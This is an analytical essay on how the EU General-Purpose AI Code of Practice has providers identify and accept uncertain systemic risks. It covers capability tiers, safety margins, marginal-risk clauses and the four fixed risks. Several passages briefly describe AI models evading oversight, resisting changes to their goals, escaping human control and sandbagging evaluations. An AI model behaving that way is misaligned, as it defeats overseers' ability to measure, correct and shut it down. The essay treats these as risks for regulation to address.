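The panel could probably do its work without a power to compel providers if more of its members could read what the Commission obtains. All members have already signed a declaration of confidentiality, so giving a secure summary to everyone who votes would add little risk. Such a summary would not help if the AI Office declined to ask the provider for information. For a new model that only a few customers can use, the panel would then have little evidence except trends in earlier models.

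## How does the Code of Practice identify risks for which data are scarce?

Before a release, a provider has its own test results, but it may know as little as the scientific panel about how people will use the model and what harm could follow. Recital (g) of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, addresses this gap by having signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". That wording covers both missing data and poor data, such as hundreds of test results from a simulation that may not resemble real life.

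Based on this principle, the recital says that signatories should take into account extrapolations of current adoption rates and of research and development trends when they identify systemic risks. For example, if the share of European law firms using a model rose from 5% to 15% in a year, its provider should consider what could go wrong at 30% or 45%, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

This is a small demand compared with the Commission's guidance of 2000, under which officials who face an uncertain risk consider whether to warn the public, restrict a product or ban it. Recital (g) does not require a provider to restrict anything or to prove that its model is safe. A provider could comply by adding a risk to its list and later concluding, with reasons, that the risk is acceptable. Listing a risk still matters, because signatories must analyse every risk they identify and decide whether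 it is acceptable, but have no such commitment for risks they do not identify.

### The weight of a recital in a voluntary code

The Code's Commitments and Measures set out what signatories "will" do, whereas its recitals record what they "recognise". A signatory can therefore hardly breach recital (g) alone, and companies that did not sign have not made the acknowledgement it contains. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI for this chapter.

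Recital (g) takes effect mainly through recital (i), which requires signatories to interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Many Measures also depend on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines by reference to the same aim. No Measure expressly prohibits a provider from leaving a risk out of its search because no incident of that kind has ever happened. But the provider would struggle to defend the omission, since a lack of data is the situation recital (g) describes.

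Recital (i) can also help a provider that wants a shorter list of risks. Where Appendix 1, which describes the risks, is ambiguous, signatories must interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A provider could argue that a harm with a negligible probability does not belong on the list, but it would need some basis for calling the probability negligible rather than unknown.

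Under recital (c), the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the systemic risk. But a provider has to scrutinise a risk to get some idea of its size, so it cannot know at the outset how much scrutiny is proportionate. If it looks briefly and finds little, it would be reasoning in a circle to conclude that a brief look was proportionate.

In an earlier version of the recital, in Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), greater uncertainty about a model's capabilities or effects was a reason for more thorough assessment and mitigation. The final recital (c) omits those words, so a provider could argue that uncertainty alone no longer justifies extra work. The omission is weak evidence of intent, because the drafters also cut the number of Commitments for these models from 16 to 10 and may just have wanted a shorter text.

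Recital (a) partly fills this gap. In it, Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean using at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A provider that is still uncertain after using a less advanced method should therefore use a better one. In practice, this may do more for poorly understood risks than recital (g), which affects only which risks go on the list.

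### An open search and a fixed list

Measure 2.1 requires the provider to conduct its own open-ended search for risks and to include four specified risks regardless of what the search finds.

Signatories first list the risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". They compile this list from five types of risk, which match the five interests named in Article 3(65) of the Act. They must draw on examples that are much broader than the fixed list and include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and the concentration of power.

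Signatories must also take into account what they know about their own and similar models, including near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. They must do the same with relevant information that the AI Office or the scientific panel sends them or publishes. Signatories may therefore have to consider a published opinion of the panel even though the AI Office is free to ignore it.

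The provider then analyses the nature of each risk. Samwald and colleagues list three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65): specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant market impact and spread across the value chain. Six further characteristics contribute to the judgement:

- the risk increases with a model's capabilities, or may emerge only in the most advanced models;
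- it increases with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than people can respond;
- it can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not weight these six characteristics or set a minimum number that a risk must have. None of the nine characteristics is a probability, and a provider can judge most of them from how a harm would happen, even when there are no past cases to count. For example, nobody can make leaked medical records secret again, so a provider can call a leak irreversible without knowing how likely one is.

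The provider also considers where a risk might come from, and Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. The other 13 concern the model's setting, such as its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could steal it. A provider can test for many of these sources before anyone has observed the harm they might cause. But finding one does not establish a systemic risk. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues pointed out that many of the listed capabilities are also important for beneficial uses.

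Finally, the provider decides which of the risks are systemic, though the Code does not specify how confident the provider must be. The provider must describe its search in the report it sends to the AI Office, but the Code does not expressly require it to list rejected risks or say why it rejected them. The Office may therefore find it hard to tell whether the provider considered a missing risk carefully or overlooked it.

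No such judgement is necessary for the four specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

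A signatory cannot leave out any of the four listed risks on the grounds that data are scarce. The fixed list is therefore a much firmer safeguard than recital (g) against omitting a risk for lack of data, but it covers only risks that the drafters already had in mind.

### An invented search: automated trading

Suppose several brokers build apps on the same model, which buys and sells shares for their customers without asking them to approve each trade, and the apps grow from 200,000 European customers in January to 600,000 in July. The model provider's staff worry that one piece of false news could lead every app to sell at once and cause a crash, though no model has ever caused one this way.

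The risk belongs on the initial list because economic security is among the Code's examples. The harm would be fast, might spread from one market to another, and would depend on the model's reach. Several of the sources of risk that the Code lists are also present, including autonomy, access to tools and interaction with other AI systems.

A significant impact on the Union market is less obvious, since 600,000 small investors may not hold enough shares to move prices much. But if the number of customers triples every six months, it will reach 1.8 million next January and 5.4 million the following July. Two counts are too few to establish a trend, and growth may slow. Under recital (g), the provider still has to consider that the number could keep tripling before it rejects the risk as too small.

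The risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. Simple trading programs can all sell at once too, so a strict reading of "specific" excludes the risk. A looser reading includes it if only advanced models are good enough for amateurs to let them trade unsupervised. The decisive question is what "specific" means legally, which better data about crashes would not answer.

### Scenarios, background information and forecasts

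Measure 2.2 requires the provider to develop "appropriate" scenarios in which each identified risk might materialise. In the trading example, one scenario might be that a false report of a bank failure appears at 9:05 and the apps start selling within a minute. The provider can test part of this by giving the same false report to 1,000 simulated accounts and counting how many sell. The result would not give the probability of a real crash, but it would give the provider a measurement of how the apps respond to such a report.

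The choice of scenario also affects how rigorously the provider must test. Its evaluators must be at least as skilled as the people who would misuse the model in that scenario. A provider that imagines only amateur criminals could therefore run weaker tests than one that imagines a professional group. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

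The third draft required providers to develop at least one scenario per risk, describe the route to harm, and consider foreseeable misuse, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". Under Measure 2.2, the number and detail of the scenarios need only be appropriate, although a later Measure on risk modelling still covers the routes to harm.

Measure 3.1 requires providers to gather information that does not depend on any particular model. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of how to do this: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts of general trends, consultation of experts, and consultation of lay people. The provider chooses which to use and how deeply to look, as appropriate for the risk. Incident databases are of little use for a harm that has never happened, so forecasts and expert judgement become more important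 as data become scarcer. Both can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect beforehand, and experts who have read the same few papers do not give independent opinions.

Measure 1.1 requires the most specific forecasts. In its risk-management framework, each signatory must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. Tiers are measurable levels of risk that the signatory defines, mainly by what a model can do. A signatory might estimate a 20% chance of exceeding its current tier for cyber offence by June 2027 and a 70% chance by June 2028. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may use surveys or forecasts produced jointly with other companies.

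These estimates are easier to check than forecasts of harm, because a model's test results will show whether it has exceeded the tier. The drafters first asked for timelines for every tier a provider had not yet reached, including tiers defined by harm. In the third draft they limited this to tiers that depend on capabilities, because respondents had argued that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict.

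The third draft required providers to give numbers where possible, and to refine and validate their estimates over time, for example against historical trends. Measures 1.1 and 1.3 of the final Code contain neither requirement, so a signatory could issue a vague range every year without ever comparing it with what happened. The estimates also cover only risks for which the provider has defined tiers. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks but not for others, so a provider may never make a forecast for a danger it discovers through its own search, such as the trading crash.

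### From the first draft to the final text

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) by the law firm Freshfields. *EU AI Act in Action*, a summary by the law firm Akin, lists six systemic risks in that draft. The list became shorter over the following eight months.

| Version | Main list of systemic risks |
|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
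| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | The same, except that automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination leaves the compulsory list |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

The second draft, from December 2024, already had a recital on precaution almost identical to recital (g), but it cited Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and signatories undertook that they "will take" trends into account. The third draft kept both the citation and the wording. The final version drops the citation and changes "will" to "should".

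The missing reference probably changes little, since the capitalised "Precautionary Principle" can hardly mean anything else in an EU document. The softer verb matters slightly more, because it turns a promise into a statement of good practice.

The chairs, the independent experts who led the drafting, had considered a much stronger requirement. The second draft's opening principles called for stricter rules on "uncertain risks of severe harm". As one way to do this, the chairs suggested that providers should either act to mitigate a severe risk or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of it. That would have come close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, in which the company must prove safety. The third draft kept the general call for stricter rules but dropped the suggestion and the numerical performance indicators the chairs had meant to use for it.

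The second draft also explained how the chairs chose the main risks. Besides the legal definition and the nature of each harm, they considered whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether providers could assess it with methods that existed or could reasonably be developed, and whether anyone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. These criteria favour risks that people have begun to study. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure would have had little chance of getting onto the compulsory list, even though the text invokes precaution. Providers would have to identify it through the open search instead.

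The final Code broadened the search for risks in one respect. Under the third draft, a provider had to add a risk to the compulsory ones only where it could reasonably foresee that its model "will pose" that risk. The final Measure 2.1 starts with every risk that "could" stem from the model. This change probably does more to help providers identify poorly documented risks than anything in recital (g).

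When the Commission published the final Code, the chairs issued a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not mention precaution or explain why the list had shrunk. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for monitoring developments in the most advanced AI, and recommended a foresight unit to do so. Recital (g) depends on this kind of work, because the Office will find it difficult to judge whether a provider's extrapolation is reasonable if it cannot follow the trends itself.

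### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it goes beyond the Act. Freshfields had already found that the first draft introduced obligations not included in the Act, and The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* gave the example of independent testing before release, which the Act does not require. The Code's rules for identifying risks also go beyond the Act. Article 55 does not mention precaution, forecasts or scenarios, and it names no particular risk that every provider must assess.

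Signing the Code is legally voluntary, but providers still face pressure to follow it. Freshfields expected the finished Code to heavily influence how the Commission interprets the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Safety and Security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide. A non-signatory may therefore have to explain to the Commission why it did less than its competitors.

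Much of the Code's identification process follows from the Act itself. A provider cannot assess "possible" systemic risks without some way of finding them, and the five types of risk come from the Act's definition. Under Article 56, a code should also identify the type and nature of systemic risks. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that parts of the list of risks might fit better in official guidelines, because "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code. Its doubt was about the form of the list, since guidelines would have given non-signatories like Meta the same list.

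Meta's objection is stronger against the forecasts in Measure 1.1. Article 55 requires a provider to assess the risks of its models, and estimating when some future model will exceed a tier is not obviously part of that. The drafters explained in the third draft that such estimates help companies prepare safeguards in time. Forecasting is sensible risk management, but a non-signatory could fairly argue that the Act does not require it.

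### Why fundamental rights are not on the fixed list

The opposite complaint is that the Code requires too little, because providers now decide whether their models pose a systemic risk to fundamental rights. Critics can point out that discrimination by automated systems is much better documented than loss of control, which every signatory must assess. They can add that the chairs included discrimination in their December 2024 list, and that one of their criteria was whether providers could assess a risk, so the chairs are unlikely to have thought that methods or data were lacking.

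Defenders of the final list can reply that precaution is meant for uncertain risks, and that other laws already deal with well-documented ones. Discrimination is illegal whatever tool an employer or a bank uses, and the Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems such as those that assess credit. This reply became somewhat weaker in 2026, when the EU postponed the main obligations for those systems. General discrimination law still applies, but it mostly helps people after someone has treated them unfairly, and they may not know that a model was involved.

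A stronger defence of leaving discrimination off the fixed list relies on a strict reading of "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. In their statement on the final Code, the chairs urged the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Under that reading, most discrimination falls outside the duties, however serious it is. But recital 110 of the Act supports a looser reading, and the list includes manipulation even though weaker models can also produce propaganda. The definition can therefore justify omitting discrimination but does not require the omission.

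Signatories still have to look for these risks. Non-discrimination and privacy are among the examples they must draw on, and discriminatory bias is one of the listed sources. The process is weak because the provider decides which risks to include and has little reason to find one that will cost it money to assess. The AI Office can counter this without amending the Code. If it publishes evidence that a certain kind of model discriminates on a large scale, signatories must take that evidence into account in their next search. A provider that still left the risk out would have to be able to defend its reasoning if the Office asked.

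## How do providers decide whether an uncertain risk is acceptable?

Once a risk is on the provider's list, the Code requires the provider to test the model, work out how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not define "acceptable". Signatories write and justify their own criteria, and may proceed with a model only if its risks meet them.

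Suppose a provider is about to release a model and is assessing cyber offence, one of the four risks every signatory must include. In its main scenario, a professional gang uses the model to break into hospital networks, encrypt patient records and demand a ransom. The provider and all its figures are invented.

### Testing the model

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. Methods include question sets, simulations and "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The provider in the example gives its model 550 hacking tasks on a simulated network, and the model completes 198 of them, or 36%.

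The result must be accurate for the test itself, which requires, for example, that the tasks have not leaked into the training data. Other researchers must be able to reproduce it. It must also be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. This last condition is the hardest to meet when the harm has never occurred, because there are no real attacks to compare with the simulation. The Code suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real world, but documenting the differences does not remove them.

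A low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out everything the model can do. Bringing this out is called elicitation, and it involves better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. Because the scenario involves a professional gang, the evaluators must be at least as skilled as one. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model detects a test and lowers its performance in response. They need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

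### From a test score to an estimate of harm

A score of 36% is not a probability of harm. Under Measure 3.3, the provider must model how the AI's abilities could lead to the damage. The gang has to find a flaw in the hospital's software, get in, spread through the network and encrypt the records, and the hospital has to be unable to restore them from a backup. The simulation covers only the early steps, so the provider needs other evidence for the later ones, such as records of past ransom attacks.

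Measure 3.4 requires providers to estimate both probability and severity, but the estimates need not be numerical. One of the Code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". This makes sense because a figure such as 3.7% would give a false impression of precision if the provider had almost no data.

However, providers can use the same word for very different probabilities. Suppose two providers both expect an attack to cost EUR 500 million and both call it unlikely. If one means a probability of 1% a year and the other 15%, their expected annual losses are EUR 5 million and EUR 75 million, but the AI Office reads the same entry in both reports. The Code partly limits this problem by requiring state-of-the-art estimation methods. A provider that wrote "unlikely" when it had the data for a defensible range would probably not meet this requirement.

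### Tiers based on capability

Because the risk estimate may be vague, the decision depends mainly on the provider's risk tiers, which are defined by what a model can do. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The provider may add other metrics to a tier, such as the risk estimate. For a risk without tiers, it must set other criteria.

The Code lets a provider base its decision on something it can measure when the probability of harm is unknown. The provider in the example sets a tier at 50% success on its hacking test, and it can apply that tier without knowing the probability of an attack on a hospital. It must still consider its analysis of that risk in its final decision. It must also justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, because the link between a 50% score and any particular amount of harm is an assumption.

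The provider's framework must describe in advance which safeguards each risk tier requires. A model that reaches a tier may still be fit for release once those safeguards are in place. The provider must also judge the overall systemic risk, since several tolerable risks may be intolerable together.

### The safety margin

The provider cannot simply compare 36% with 50%. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

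- **The source of the risk may change**, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment may be wrong**, for example because of poor elicitation, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards may fail**, because someone gets round them, switches them off or turns them to another purpose.

The table applies the first two to the invented model.

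| Step | Percentage points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 36 | 36% |
| Incomplete elicitation | + 8 | 44% |
| Improvement after the assessment | + 5 | 49% |
| Statistical error | + 4 | 53% |

The total exceeds 50%, so the provider treats the tier as reached, although the model never scored above 36%.

The provider needs a reason for each addition. Statistical error is the easiest to calculate. With 550 tasks and a success rate of 36%, the usual 95% range extends about 4 points either way. With only 100 tasks, it would extend more than 9 points and raise the total to 58%, so a provider that tests less has to allow for more error. The 8 points for elicitation might be based on how much higher outside testers scored with the provider's previous model than the provider did. The 5 points for later improvement might reflect how much earlier models gained when customers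 connected them to better tools.

The Code does not specify how to combine the three figures, and the method can change the outcome. Adding them assumes the worst case for all three at once. Statisticians usually combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives a margin of about 10 points and a total of 46%, below the tier. But that method suits random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. Incomplete elicitation and later improvement both mean that the model's true ability is higher than its score, so simple addition is easier to defend here.

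The table leaves out safeguard failure because it affects what people can do with the model rather than what the model is able to do, but it matters at the next stage. Suppose the provider's framework calls for a filter that blocks at least 90 of 100 attack requests, and its filter blocks 97 in tests. A real gang can keep trying for months and share whatever works. If the provider therefore expects the filter to block only 80 in 100, it needs another safeguard. The Code requires providers to test safeguards under this sort of pressure and to allow for the chance that they become less effective.

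### When the provider may proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first take appropriate measures. It may have to withhold the model, restrict who can use it or withdraw it from the market. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

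The rule covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. A company could therefore have to stop a training run if, for example, it lacked adequate protection against theft of the resulting model.

Measure 4.2 also requires signatories to act when it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they will soon no longer be able to call the risk acceptable. Article 3(65) of the Act applies those words to a model's effects on the public, but here they apply to the provider's own future judgement, which it can predict much more easily. Suppose the invented model had totalled only 47%, but the provider planned an update in two months that would add 6 points. The provider would have to prepare the safeguards for the higher tier before going ahead, even though the model had not yet reached that tier.

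The Code does not define "soon". Six months is a plausible minimum, because the provider's report to the AI Office must describe how it intends to develop the model over that period. A provider that describes a planned improvement can hardly treat the consequences of that improvement as unforeseeable elsewhere in the same report.

### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain its decision in the Model Report it prepares for the AI Office on each model. The provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or anyone else influenced the decision.

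In the hospital example, the provider would need to include an entry explaining why it set the tier at 50%, where the 8 and 5 points came from, and why the filter and other safeguards are enough. The conditions might include a score of 45% in a later test or a published method for defeating the filter. Elsewhere in the report, the provider must supply all the test results relevant to understanding the risk and at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test. The samples let the Office see, for instance, whether the model failed a task or refused to attempt it.

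Under the Code, companies should also separate the people who check the risk from those who profit from the release. A signatory is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, a senior executive who does not run research or product development monitors the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the Measure that allocates these responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and offers a detailed checklist.

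The provider must give the Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office does not have to approve the report before release, so it may first read the justification on release day. If the Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as it sends without delay an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding.

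Under Measure 7.6, the provider must reopen the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include the occurrence of a condition the provider listed, a near miss involving a similar model, and an increase in the computing power the model uses to answer questions, which the Act's training-compute threshold does not count. If the provider itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

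The provider must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if a model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if another model will replace it as the provider's most capable within a month.

Some of the grounds for reopening the decision will come from monitoring how customers use the model. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how this information can complement pre-release tests, according to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. In the hospital example, a sudden rise in blocked requests from a few accounts might show the provider that a real gang was trying to do what its scenario described.

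### A lighter route for "similarly safe or safer" models

To avoid wasteful repetition for every minor version, Appendix 2 lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model". Suppose the hypothetical provider makes a smaller, cheaper version of its model. The version qualifies for lighter treatment if the provider foresees no materially different route to harm, the version scores no higher than the original on the relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference is likely to increase the risk materially. The Code allows small gains in ability if they do not materially increase the risk.

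The provider then does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the version is similarly safe for every identified risk, the provider also does not need to make the six-monthly updates. It must still identify the risks and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is sound. It must also include a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it does not know about the reference model.

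A series of small gains could add up to a large one if each version served as the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this because a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and a model that took the lighter route has arguably not done so. The provider would then have to keep comparing new versions with the original.

The exemption for older models is a greater weakness. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can be used as a reference without having gone through the full procedure. The provider must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, but it may lack such grounds only because nobody has examined the risks thoroughly.

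If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, but it cannot ignore a newly discovered danger in the meantime. For example, a serious incident involving the reference model is a reason to reopen the report on the similar model.

### "Marginal risk" and unsafe competitors

The lighter route compares a model with one that the provider considers safe. Some companies' frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which compare a model with competitors' models that may be unsafe. The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help elsewhere, one more source adds little harm. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed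 and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

At the July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, the AI Office said that providers should use these marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. According to the European Commission, signatories set up the Taskforce to apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, dates the Office's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes the conditions as strict requirements of evidence and procedure. It interprets them to mean that a provider must document which competing model it is using as a comparison and which checks it will still carry out, and that the Office may reject that evidence. The magazine adds that the Office has not yet settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

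Accounts of the meeting differ slightly on what such a clause permits. One CADE Project summary describes a provider changing its approach to safety, while the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes it advancing its models' capabilities. Pointing to what is already available seems a weaker justification for building a more dangerous model than for relaxing a filter on an existing one.

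The Code itself allows marginal-risk reasoning in one place. A model is exempt from the commitment on security against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The comparison is fairly reliable because anyone can test the downloadable model, and nobody can effectively recall it after release.

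It is much less reliable for a competitor's model that runs only on the competitor's servers. Suppose such a model already enables EUR 200 million of damage a year, and the invented provider estimates that releasing its own model with weak safeguards would add EUR 10 million. If five companies reason this way, they add EUR 50 million in total, though each can call its own share small. If the Commission then forces the first competitor to withdraw its model, the criminals can switch to the others, and the EUR 200 million of damage continues. Digital Magazin also warns of a race to the bottom in which companies justify themselves by pointing to one another.

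Under Measure 4.2, the test is whether the risks stemming from the provider's own model are acceptable, with no exception for what competitors do. A provider can therefore use a marginal-risk clause only as part of its acceptance criteria, which it must justify to the AI Office. The Office insisted at a taskforce meeting that such clauses apply only in exceptional circumstances. That position fits the text of the measure well, but it does not bind a court.

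### Precaution in companies' own decisions

Before the Act's duties began to apply in August 2025, some developers were already treating models as dangerous when test results were uncertain. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out the need, as it had for earlier models. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

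These decisions have the same effect as the safety margin in the example, but they involve no calculation. The company can place a model above the tier on a reasonable suspicion but needs good evidence to keep it below. The burden falls partly on legitimate users. A filter designed to stop someone making a pathogen may also block a student's harmless question about viruses, and if the model was never dangerous, the filter benefits nobody.

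Anthropic used a different safeguard for Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the company gave access only to selected and vetted partners, to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. The article considers this the kind of measure the Code refers to, and the Code does list access for vetted users among its example safeguards. Restricted access does not make the model less capable, so the model stays in the same tier, but it changes the probability that a criminal gets to use it. That probability depends on how well Anthropic vets its partners. The article relies on Anthropic's own explanation and does not report any view from the AI Office.

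OpenAI has also explained how its safety, security and transparency practices fit the Code. Daws (2026) reported on this explanation in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The explanation is the company's own view of its compliance.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows how a framework written for the Code might look. Its hypothetical developer sets a cyber offence tier at the point where a model can, with 50% reliability, solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must be able to protect such a model against theft by most malicious attackers before developing it, and must check who outsiders are before giving them access to its advanced hacking abilities. It also runs quick tests during training, for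 instance each time the effective computing power doubles.

METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers and that the tier descriptions do not always explain how to measure them, so it does not recommend the template as a safe standard. Even the fairly precise cyber tier requires measuring how long human experts take. If the experts in the sample are slow, an easy task will count as an eight-hour one, and the model will seem to reach the tier before it actually does.

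### Who chooses the threshold?

The main objection to this procedure is that the regulated company decides how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. In her view, nobody holds providers accountable for these choices or requires that they be disclosed as choices.

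In the invented example, the provider could use such choices to bring the model below the tier without making a false statement. If the tier were set at 60% instead of 50%, the model's total of 53% would be below it. If the provider allowed 4 points for incomplete elicitation instead of 8, the total would be 49%, just below the original tier. The provider could also lower the score by choosing harder tasks, without changing the model.

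Under the Code, the provider both evaluates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, and public officials become involved afterwards. This is an unusual way to decide what risk society should bear. The Commission's guidance on the precautionary principle leaves that decision to public officials.

The Code requires a signatory's framework to explain its criteria for accepting risk, and its Model Report to explain how the model meets them. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing any methods they rely on to show that they follow the Code. They must give this information to the AI Office if it asks. Martino Lena's claim that nothing compels disclosure is therefore too strong for signatories. Her point about comparison is stronger, because each provider can define its tiers with its own tests, and the Office may be unable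 to tell whether one company's 50% is stricter than another's 60%. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show providers' choices without dictating them.

The Code also requires providers to have qualified outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, except on the lighter route or when the provider has searched properly and found nobody suitable. A provider that finds nobody must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and they suggested, among other things, clearer criteria for financial independence. An evaluator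 that depends on providers for its income may hesitate to report unfavourable results.

Outside evaluators can correct the 36% measurement in the example, and perhaps the 8 points for elicitation, but the provider chooses the 50% tier. If that tier is in the wrong place, a better measurement does not help.

The AI Office can disagree with a provider's conclusion. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thinks the Office's requests of August 2026 give some insight into what it expects of providers. The Code also gives the Office a standard to apply, because it requires a provider's framework to be at least state of the art. If four companies required strict safeguards at 50% on a comparable test and a fifth waited until 80%, the fifth would need a strong justification for waiting.

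The comparison only works if some companies are strict. If all of them chose 80%, none would stand out, and the Code contains no figure the Office could use to show that they were all too lenient. The Office would have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable and defend that decision, in court if necessary.

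## Are the four risks named in the Code speculative?

The Code's fixed list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, harmful manipulation, cyber offence and loss of control. The charge against this list is that it makes companies spend money on dangers that exist mainly on paper. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The law should regulate only harms for which there is evidence.
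2. When the drafters settled the list in July 2025, there was no such evidence for these four risks.
3. The duties therefore regulate speculation.

Carey comes close to this view but does not go as far. Carey compares AI with nuclear power in its early decades, when engineers had not run reactors for long enough to learn how they could go wrong. But Carey is criticising the whole legal category of systemic risk, and still considers regulation essential. Carey also accepts that AI in critical infrastructure poses tangible, measurable threats to life, and has more doubts about threats to democracy and fundamental rights, which are harder to quantify.

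The usual reply is that waiting for proof is also a choice, and people may get hurt if it is the wrong one. Chloé Touzet's advice not to wait for a "warning shot", reported by Soares, rests on this reasoning.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI abilities improve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Officials who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious damage.

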